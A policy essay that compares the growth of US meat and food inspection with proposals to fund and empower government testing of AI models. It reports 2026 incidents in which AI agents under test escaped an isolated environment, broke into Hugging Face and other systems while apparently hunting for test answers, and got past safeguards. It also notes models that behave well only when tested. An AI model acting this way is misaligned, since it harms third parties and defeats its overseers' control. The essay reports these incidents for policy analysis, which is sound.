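The food record seems to favour building capacity before a crisis. The meat service spent fifteen years building a base and then roughly tripled in two years, while the food and drugs service started with no inspectors and had only 45 by 1914. But Congress also gave meat inspection ten times as much money, which alone could explain the difference.

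Money probably determined how large each service became, but how soon it did its job well depended on experience. The Bureau of Chemistry had plenty of applicants, so more money would have let it hire more inspectors in 1907. But those inspectors would not have known what to do, because the bureau took until about 1921 to work that out. The meat bureau already had a rulebook and experienced people to supervise its recruits.

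But the food record also supports Bullock's pattern. For six years before *The Jungle*, the meat bureau turned away plants that wanted inspection because Congress would not pay for it, and the possibility of a scandal did not persuade Congress to expand the service. The inspection capacity that proved so useful in 1906 existed because European governments had shut out American pork and exporters were losing money.

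If CAISSI could grow as fast as the meat service did, tripling in two years, its 28 people would become 84, less than half of the roughly 185 in the Institute for Progress's full centre. To reach 185 in that time, it would need a core of about 62 people. At the institute's figure of $350,000 a person, they would cost nearly $22 million a year. That is a little more than the House bill would provide, and a little less than the $26 million for the institute's limited centre or the $27 million in the president's request. By this rough measure, the modest proposals are worth having, and the present budget leaves CAISSI too small to expand in time.

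Small organisations can often grow faster in proportion than large ones, so 62 may be too cautious. Britain's institute did better than either side's argument would predict. It opened in November 2023, and by July 2026 it had more than three times the American centre's staff. No disaster had come first, so alarm in the ordinary sense isn't a requirement. Britain also didn't have fifteen years of experience to build on. Its ministers decided to spend the money, but the institute still needed most of three years to reach its present size.

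### Two years at the present rate of progress

Two years was fast for the meat bureau, but whether it is fast enough for AI depends on how much the models change in that time. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

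*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double about 6.7 times in two years, a roughly hundredfold increase. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a hundredfold increase would mean tasks of about 2,700 hours, or some sixteen months of one person's full-time work.

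This is arithmetic on a trend, not a forecast. The table applies the same calculation to other delays from the history of food regulation and in the bills before Congress, and its last row shows how quickly the calculation stops making sense.

| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| From *The Jungle* to the 1906 meat law | 4 months | 1.1 | 2 times |
| Before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect | 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
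| For the meat service to triple | 2 years | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| From the 1891 meat law to the 1906 law | 15 years | 50 | About a quadrillion times |

A horizon a quadrillion times longer would far exceed the age of the universe. The trend must slow or stop being meaningful well before then, but nobody knows when.

The figure is less fragile over a couple of years than it looks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the human experts needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, the horizon would grow by a factor of between 67 and 170 in two years. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible error changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But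 at the current pace horizons grow by that much in a little over four months, so such an error would change the dates more than the conclusion. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and might change the doubling time.

Measuring a model with a hundredfold longer horizon takes more expert time, because testers have to find out how long a person needs for each task. The longer horizon doesn't make the model a hundred times more dangerous or give testers a hundred times more work overall. If three experts attempt every task, a one-hour task takes three hours of their time and a 27-hour task takes 81. A 2,700-hour task would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of paid work, for one task in one test. METR already uses estimates for tasks that no human completed. It also says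 that its limited capacity delays some measurements and makes it skip some models entirely.

A testing service that tripled in two years could therefore still fall behind. This supports the case for starting now, but it weakens the Institute for Progress's assumption that tests will last for years, since tests written for today's models will probably be too easy within a year or two. A group of people who know how to write new tests would last, and it is hard to assemble one in the months after an alarm.

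### What the incidents of 2026 changed

AI security incidents in 2026 provide a new test of the scandal explanation. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its software had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the system's hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The system got out and reached Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. About 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets. It had detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, Taylor writes. Systems from Anthropic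 and Meta also broke into other organisations' computers during tests that summer.

In June an OpenAI agent had also got into a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of it only in September. In October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form during testing. Officials had not processed any of them.

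This was much better evidence than *The Jungle*, because the companies confirmed the main facts themselves. It probably caused less public anger, since Americans in 1906 had the canned meat in their kitchens, while few people in 2026 had heard of Hugging Face. It is still a reasonable test, because officials were frightened, newspapers ran front-page stories and a well-known company was at fault.

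On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded by suing OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had disclosed only 27. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint asks the court to order changes, take away profits and impose $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, but they could be far larger if it counted misled customers. OpenAI replied that every major AI company has found the same problem and that the suit singles it out.

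California Attorney General Rob Bonta had to rely on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. Similarly, in 1937 the FDA could seize a deadly medicine only because its label misused the word "elixir". If Bonta wins, the case could change how OpenAI runs its tests, but it would not give California anyone who can test a model.

On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty on AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). The regulator would enforce legal standards on every company that wants to offer the most advanced models in Australia (Associated Press, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) had reported in September that new laws might start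 in 2027. None of these measures was in place by early December.

In Washington, the Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, and that this was not voluntary. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Three days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. That would be a serious loss for a centre that can afford about 28 people.

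Congress had made little progress on funding either. In August lawmakers had agreed on a short-term deal to keep the government running through December (Fischler, 2026, *Funding deal could spare agencies another shutdown fight*). The Senate's spending bill for the Commerce Department was still a committee draft on 12 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and does not mention CAISSI, though the bill itself could still set aside money for it.

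| Government | New powers by early December | New money and staff |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Duty to report incidents, with no stated penalty | No full-year budget yet; plan to move three senior CAISSI officials |
| California | None; a lawsuit under existing law | None announced |
| Australia | None yet; a regulator and reporting duty promised | None yet |

In 1906 Roosevelt signed the meat law 124 days after *The Jungle* came out. By 5 December 2026, 137 days had passed since OpenAI's announcement, and Congress had passed no law on testing AI. Only one bill to strengthen the centre had made progress, and the House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, before the announcement (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The president requested $27 million even earlier, before the release of Mythos.

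It is too early to conclude from this that the scandal explanation fails. Prussia took 12 years to act on a far worse alarm, and the bills in Congress became stronger after the summer. So far, governments have quickly taken cheap steps, such as suing, making announcements and demanding reports, but have put off hiring. Britain did much the same in 1860.

The year is a bigger problem for people who expect alarm to bring funding. They can say that this alarm was too small because nobody was hurt, and they may be right. But if they say the same of every alarm that brings no money, no evidence could disprove their theory, and Congress can't use it to decide what to wait for. Australia should provide a better test. If its regulator can examine an advanced model competently by the end of 2028, a government can build this capacity quickly after a fright. If it is still recruiting, people who want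 to build capacity before a crisis will have a strong modern example alongside the Bureau of Chemistry.

### Fertiliser and the university testing stations

Some testing services began without a disaster or a public scare. Robbins (2026), in *Toward University AI Testing Stations*, wants universities to copy one of these, the agricultural experiment station, for AI. In the nineteenth century, dealers sold American farmers chemical fertiliser with false labels, and farmers couldn't see how much plant food was in a sack. Chemists could measure it, so state legislatures paid for stations at universities to test the products and publish the results. Robbins places the first permanent station at Yale. In 1887 Congress passed the Hatch Act, which funded one in every state.

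Robbins would set up similar stations for AI, where scholars would test models in their own fields and publish every result, including the failures. AI companies already pay experts to grade their models' answers, but they keep the grades private. Robbins worries mainly about factual accuracy. A model is more likely to get a fact right if many pages of its training text mention it, so a new study that changes how doctors treat a cancer may have little influence compared with thousands of older pages. A university oncologist would notice the resulting mistake, but the public has no reliable way to find out about it.

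Legislators will ask why taxpayers should pay for testing that companies already do. Robbins answers that the public would be getting product comparisons it could trust. She adds that a company that spends money on accuracy benefits when buyers can recognise that accuracy. Honest jam makers were in the same position in the 1890s, and some supported a food law.

The precedent is better than Robbins suggests, because fertiliser testing later helped food control. Farmers wanted accurately labelled fertiliser, and the government chemists' association was founded to settle disagreements over it. Nobody had planned for a food law, but the association later supplied the methods for the first federal food rules. Meat inspection also began because an organised group wanted to stop a commercial loss. Both cases count against the claim that capacity comes only after public alarm, since steady complaints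 from people who were losing money were enough.

University stations would train people, develop methods and build a public record of results, all of which a government could use later. But they would not test for the dangers that concern CAISI. Robbins aims at reliability, and checking a model's dates doesn't prepare a historian to test whether it can hack into a hospital's computers. The stations would also mostly test models already on sale, while the Hugging Face attack happened during a company's internal testing. Many of the best-qualified scholars already work for the AI companies, and a station would have to decide whether they could evaluate their own clients' models.

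Publishing everything also has drawbacks. Taylor, who wants CAISSI to publish some of its tests, answers the worry about helping attackers by noting that the cryptographic algorithms that protect federal systems are public. But a good cipher stays strong when everyone knows how it works, while a test is spoiled once a developer can train a model on its questions. A station could publish its results immediately and release each set of questions after it stops using them.

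Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that the industry pay instead, with the leading companies funding a standards body and volunteering their models for testing up to thirty days before release. This could start soon and would not need an appropriation. Taylor objects that it places the testing inside the companies being tested, which is also a weakness of the audits the companies promised the White House.

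The quickest route Taylor proposes is government purchasing. Federal agencies buy a lot of AI, and they could refuse any system without evidence from a public set of tests. NIST has run a programme of this kind since 1995 for the modules that encrypt government data, and Taylor credits it with creating the market for trustworthy modules. A similar rule for AI would work somewhat like the meat stamp, because companies that wanted the sale would have a reason to want enough testers. An administration could begin with a few contracts before anyone was hurt. The risk is that CAISI, at its present size, could not keep up with the requests, and agencies would either wait for their software or start accepting the companies' own test results.

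## Where food inspection is a poor model for AI testing

A purchasing rule modelled on the meat stamp would assume that officials can examine an AI model, mark it as sound and rely on the mark. That works for beef because the carcass that reaches Boston is the one the inspector saw in Chicago, but customers may use an AI model in a form that no tester examined.

Politicians who want the government to check AI before release usually compare it to drugs. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), which opposes the idea, reports that in the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release. The order Trump signed in June instead made government reviews voluntary.

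The most careful study of the comparison is *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), co-written by Daniel Carpenter, whose theory of agency reputation explains much of Harvey Wiley's success. The paper concludes that a simple version of drug-style approval would be a poor fit for the most advanced models, though Carpenter and Ezell add that their argument does not prove such approval impossible.

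### What approval rules depend on

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. The firm tests more thoroughly because it needs approval, and the regulator can insist on better tests because it can block the sale. Drug companies also earn the most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one.

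Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that let this system work for drugs. The table applies the same conditions to meat after 1906 and to AI.

| Condition | New drugs | Meat after 1906 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to regulate | The molecule | The carcass and the plant | Unclear, because people modify models |
| Known firms | Companies that apply for approval | Plants that apply for inspection | A few leading developers, and many firms that adapt their models |
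| Tests that measure the risk | Trials that look for known side effects | Good for visible disease, poor for bacteria | Better for hacking than for most other dangers |
| Testing the regulator can see | Registered trials | Inspectors do it themselves | Mostly up to the developer |
| Development the regulator can see | Hard to hide | Hard to hide | Large training runs may be visible, smaller changes are not |
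| An industry that helps enforcement | Few enough firms, with doctors and insurers as a check | Railways that refuse unmarked meat | Few large developers, but nobody in the railways' position |

Several of these conditions could improve. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that data centre operators could report it. If the cost of training keeps the number of developers small, a regulator could keep track of them all. Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that lighter rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents, could teach officials what a stricter system would need. The 1906 Food and Drugs Act, which let the government act only after a product was on sale, did this for drugs.

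### A model can change after the test

After a model's release, its developer can train it further, and so can customers if the developer permits it. This fine-tuning can change what the model will do. Customers can also connect the model to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell ask how much a model can be modified before it counts as a new product that needs a new test. Without an answer, officials would also struggle to learn from accidents, because a failure in one version may reveal little about the others. Doctors, by contrast, can pool reports from thousands of patients because all of them took the same drug.

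Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made a blunter version of this argument in 2023, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They wrote that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them.

But meat also changed after inspection. Before 1906, packers put government labels on cans whose contents no inspector had checked since slaughter. Congress responded by sending inspectors into the processing rooms. Since 1996, officials have also judged slaughterhouses partly by how well they control contamination over time. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor how a company builds and changes its models. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue for something like this in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, with limits on development and deployment that outsiders can verify and audit.

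This reply works for models that run on the developer's own computers, where the developer controls the changes. It fails once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then alter a private copy. The difference is a reason to oversee hosted models through a different kind of institution, one that stays inside the company instead of issuing a certificate, and to test models earlier if their weights will be published, since testing is useful only before publication.

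### Dangers can spread between models

A drug that fails its trials usually stays unreleased and hurts nobody. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unreleased AI model can still do harm, because a thief could copy it or a rival could build something similar. A rival can also use "distillation", training one model on another's answers. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on 22 July 2026 that the government had information that the Chinese company Moonshot had built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. If so, an American test of Fable did not cover K3, a model with some of the same abilities, and no American inspector could demand to see K3.

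The meat bureau's original job, however, was to fight contagion, which it did by testing animals and killing the infected ones. Nobody can find and destroy the copies of an AI model that way. Officials can still make copying harder by checking a company's security and its defences against mass querying.

Carpenter and Ezell think foreign rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because AI developers could move to countries with weaker rules. They add that European drug rules, once laxer than American ones, became stricter over time instead of dragging the American standard down. The food record is mildly encouraging, since Germany's refusal of American pork forced the United States to build a real inspection system in 1891. But China has less reason to follow American AI rules than American packers had to satisfy Germany, so I don't expect trade pressure alone to work.

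The risk of copying is mainly a reason to start checks earlier. A check at the point of sale is too late if someone can steal the model during development. It would also have missed the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI's internal testing. Drug regulation already includes an earlier check, since a company needs the FDA's permission to study a new drug in people. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of also requiring approval for large training runs.

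### Nobody has a full list of the harms

Carpenter and Ezell consider the difficulty of estimating AI's risks perhaps the most important misfit. When the FDA reviews a drug, it knows that many drugs damage the liver, how to measure the damage, and how to estimate its frequency from a trial. For AI, experts may be able to list a danger but have no sound way to give it a probability. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of, and testers tend to look for what they can already imagine. American regulators ran stress tests on financial firms before the 2008 crisis, for example, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards, a problem that meat inspectors do not face.

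Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute predicts in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that mandatory government vetting would do little for security while harming innovation and competition.

The food inspectors of 1906 did not have a full list of harms either. For most of a century, they and their successors passed healthy-looking carcasses that carried salmonella. That is a good reason to doubt that an inspection stamp proves meat is safe, but removing the inspectors would not have helped, because they did find visible tuberculosis.

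Some AI dangers are also easier to measure than others. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a practice network, and they can repeat the attempt. Just Security's commentary on the June order notes that the order sets up a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability, which a mandatory system would need, and criticises the administration for not making the review binding.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, offers a reply in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The paper cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On that view, some of today's uncertainty about AI exists because no regulator demands evidence. That is probably too generous to the FDA, since Carpenter and Ezell credit advances in pharmacology and statistics that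 developed alongside the agency. Even so, waiting for better knowledge before testing anything could be a mistake.

So the uncertainty is a reason to start earlier, and also to give officials a narrower veto than the FDA has. Officials could reasonably block a model for what it did in a hacking test, but blocking one because of a danger that nobody can yet describe would be much harder to justify. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a horrifying scenario should not automatically lead to the strictest rule.

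### Veterinary colleges already existed

The meat bureau could hire 320 more veterinarians in two years because colleges had already trained them. No college trains AI evaluators in that way, and the testing methods are still new. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell described the testing of advanced models as largely unstandardised.

Thierer and Chilson go further and doubt that one agency could have the right expertise. They argue that an agency for all AI would have to understand transport, policing, music and games, and would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

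This comparison makes the meat bureau look a little better than it was. Many of the colleges were poor until the bureau's hiring rules forced them to improve, and its staff had to work out for themselves how to check pork for worms quickly. The Bureau of Chemistry is a closer match for AI, and it took about fourteen years to develop a settled method for its inspectors.

Thierer and Chilson make a persuasive case against an agency that would judge every use of AI. AI Now partly agrees, since it thinks FDA-style approval works best for a particular application, where officials can define success and failure. A bank regulator is better placed than a testing centre to judge software that approves loans. But whether a model can find flaws in a power company's computers doesn't depend on which industry buys it, and Thierer and Chilson accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge.

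The argument for starting early is strongest here, because money can't speed up the invention of a new method. There is also a case for less new government in one respect, since the specialised testing centre can be fairly small if existing agencies handle ordinary uses of AI.

### Some harms could not be undone

Bad food harmed people one batch at a time, which limited the damage. The Hedersleben outbreak ended after 101 deaths, and in 1937 the FDA recovered most of the poisonous elixir. People learned from each disaster, and governments usually passed better laws afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell like this kind of learning but note that it could fail for AI, because the worst outcomes might create conditions that are "hard to escape". In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute asks "how do you recall bytes when something goes wrong?"

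A company can sometimes recall an AI model quickly. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone by midnight, according to the R Street Institute. But switching off a hosted model does not disable a stolen copy or undo harm the model has already helped someone do.

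The importance of this difference depends on how likely the worst outcomes are. People disagree about that, and the history of food inspection is unlikely to settle it. Those who think the worst outcomes are remote will see little reason here to change anything. For everyone else, the difference is a strong reason to start earlier, because expanding after the first disaster is sensible only if that disaster is survivable. That assumption is also the weakest part of the case for waiting until alarm brings funding.

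### Testers need the company's permission

A food inspector who couldn't get into a cannery could still buy its peas in a shop and test them. An AI tester can also buy access to a released model, but needs the developer's help to test one before release or without its safeguards. The developer can therefore affect who tests the model, when, and with how much information. Tech Policy Press makes this criticism of the American centre, which has testing agreements with the leading developers, saying that its security tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. METR also gets its early access from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre's findings.

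AI Now adds that AI testers depend on the industry they test in a way that meat inspectors never did. Testing needs a great deal of computing power, and the main companies that rent it out in the United States, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell AI.

Most of this is a gap in the law that Congress could close, as it did when it gave meat inspectors the right to enter plants. The European Union has already given its AI Office the power to demand access. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting of AI in the United States, which already vets cars and medicines.

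Legal access would not be enough by itself. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and the American AI centre has the budget for about 28 people. Even the FDA loses track of drugs after it approves them. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

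The dependence on companies is a reason for a different kind of institution, with its own legal right of access and its own computers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) describes another option that the industry and the administration might agree on, a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Member companies would presumably have to cooperate with it, which would help with access, but if they paid for it, they might expect some say in how it worked. AI Now has the same worry about the FDA, which relies heavily on industry fees and has to report to the companies on how it spends them.

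### The case that government vetting is arbitrary

The strongest argument for less government testing is how the US government acted in 2026. It restricted Anthropic's models three days after their launch, without published criteria, and they were unavailable for 18 days. The government was responding to a report from outside researchers that they had got around Fable's safeguards. The Cato Institute (2026) described the method as narrow, and R Street says the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict.

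OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and said this should not become the "long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer.

In August the White House decided to keep its testing framework secret from everyone except participating companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

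In July the Cato Institute called this "a licensing system in disguise". Outsiders didn't know what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what had made them safe enough to bring back. Londoño (2026), also at Cato, argues that an evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims, which a secret one can't do. Openness can reassure people even when a test is weak. In 1891, for example, foreign officials watched American inspectors, and their governments accepted the trichinae certificates.

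These objections are sound, but they apply to power without inspection. The meat bureau published its rules on diseased carcasses, and the inspector's finding decided what happened to the meat. Cato concedes that an FDA-style process, which it dislikes, would at least provide due process and some predictability, and it asks Congress to write a law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the shutdown on the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and of proportionate remedies. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, wants a president to be able to restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure and court review.

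A law would also have to withstand legal objections that meat packers could not raise. AI models produce text, so a rule requiring permission to release one might conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. AI Now also notes that since 2024 American courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress would therefore need to spell out the regulator's powers, as it did in 1906 for meat but not for drugs.

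The complaint about delay is harder to answer. Inspecting a carcass took minutes, and beef did not improve from one year to the next. AI developers replace their models roughly every six months. The 30 days of early access that the June order allows for would take about a sixth of that time, and the 90 days in an earlier draft would have taken half. Companies could shorten the wait by letting testers work during development, but any compulsory review would still be a burden, and large firms could bear it more easily than small ones.

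The critics' best statistic comes from Javorsky, although she disagrees with them. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She thinks regulators' growing caution was a key cause, along with companies having already made the easiest discoveries. Nobody knows how much of the fall the FDA caused, but even a small share would be a serious loss in a field that moves as fast as AI.

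Some critics would therefore leave AI to existing law and voluntary standards. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe this position and agree with one of its premises, that AI will be unusually hard to regulate well. The delays are a good reason to test ordinary models less and to let only a short list of dangers hold up a release. They are a weaker reason not to test the few models that might cause great harm, since a useful model that arrives a month late is still useful.

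### What the AI Now Institute would keep

The AI Now Institute reads the FDA's history as a series of scandals that led to laws in 1906, 1938 and 1962, which leaves out the slow work by officials that made those laws possible. The institute takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. Many of the experts it convened answered "No, at least not in that exact form" when asked whether there should be an FDA for AI. For general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance, the institute suggests looking instead to how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

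It still finds several things worth copying, most importantly the requirement for approval before sale, when a company has the most reason to cooperate. The FDA's influence drops sharply once a drug is on the market. Food history supports this, since the government could hold back unsound meat at once but had to go to court over unsound peas. Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the maker. Cato would object that an administration can abuse this power, and 2026 provides a good example. Publishing the standard and allowing appeals would help guard against abuse, and the FDA does both better than the White House did.

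AI Now also wants developers to show that their products work, as drug makers have had to since 1962. It says most AI policy focuses on harm, so nobody can weigh the risks against benefits that companies have claimed but not proven. Requiring proof would make most sense for specific uses, such as software that reads X-rays, and existing agencies could ask for it without a new testing centre.

The FDA does not enforce its decisions alone. Doctors can decline to prescribe a weak drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it, much as railways refused unmarked meat. AI has few such intermediaries so far. Insurers, banks and hospitals could fill this role by asking for test results before they buy or insure a system, but only if somebody publishes the results.
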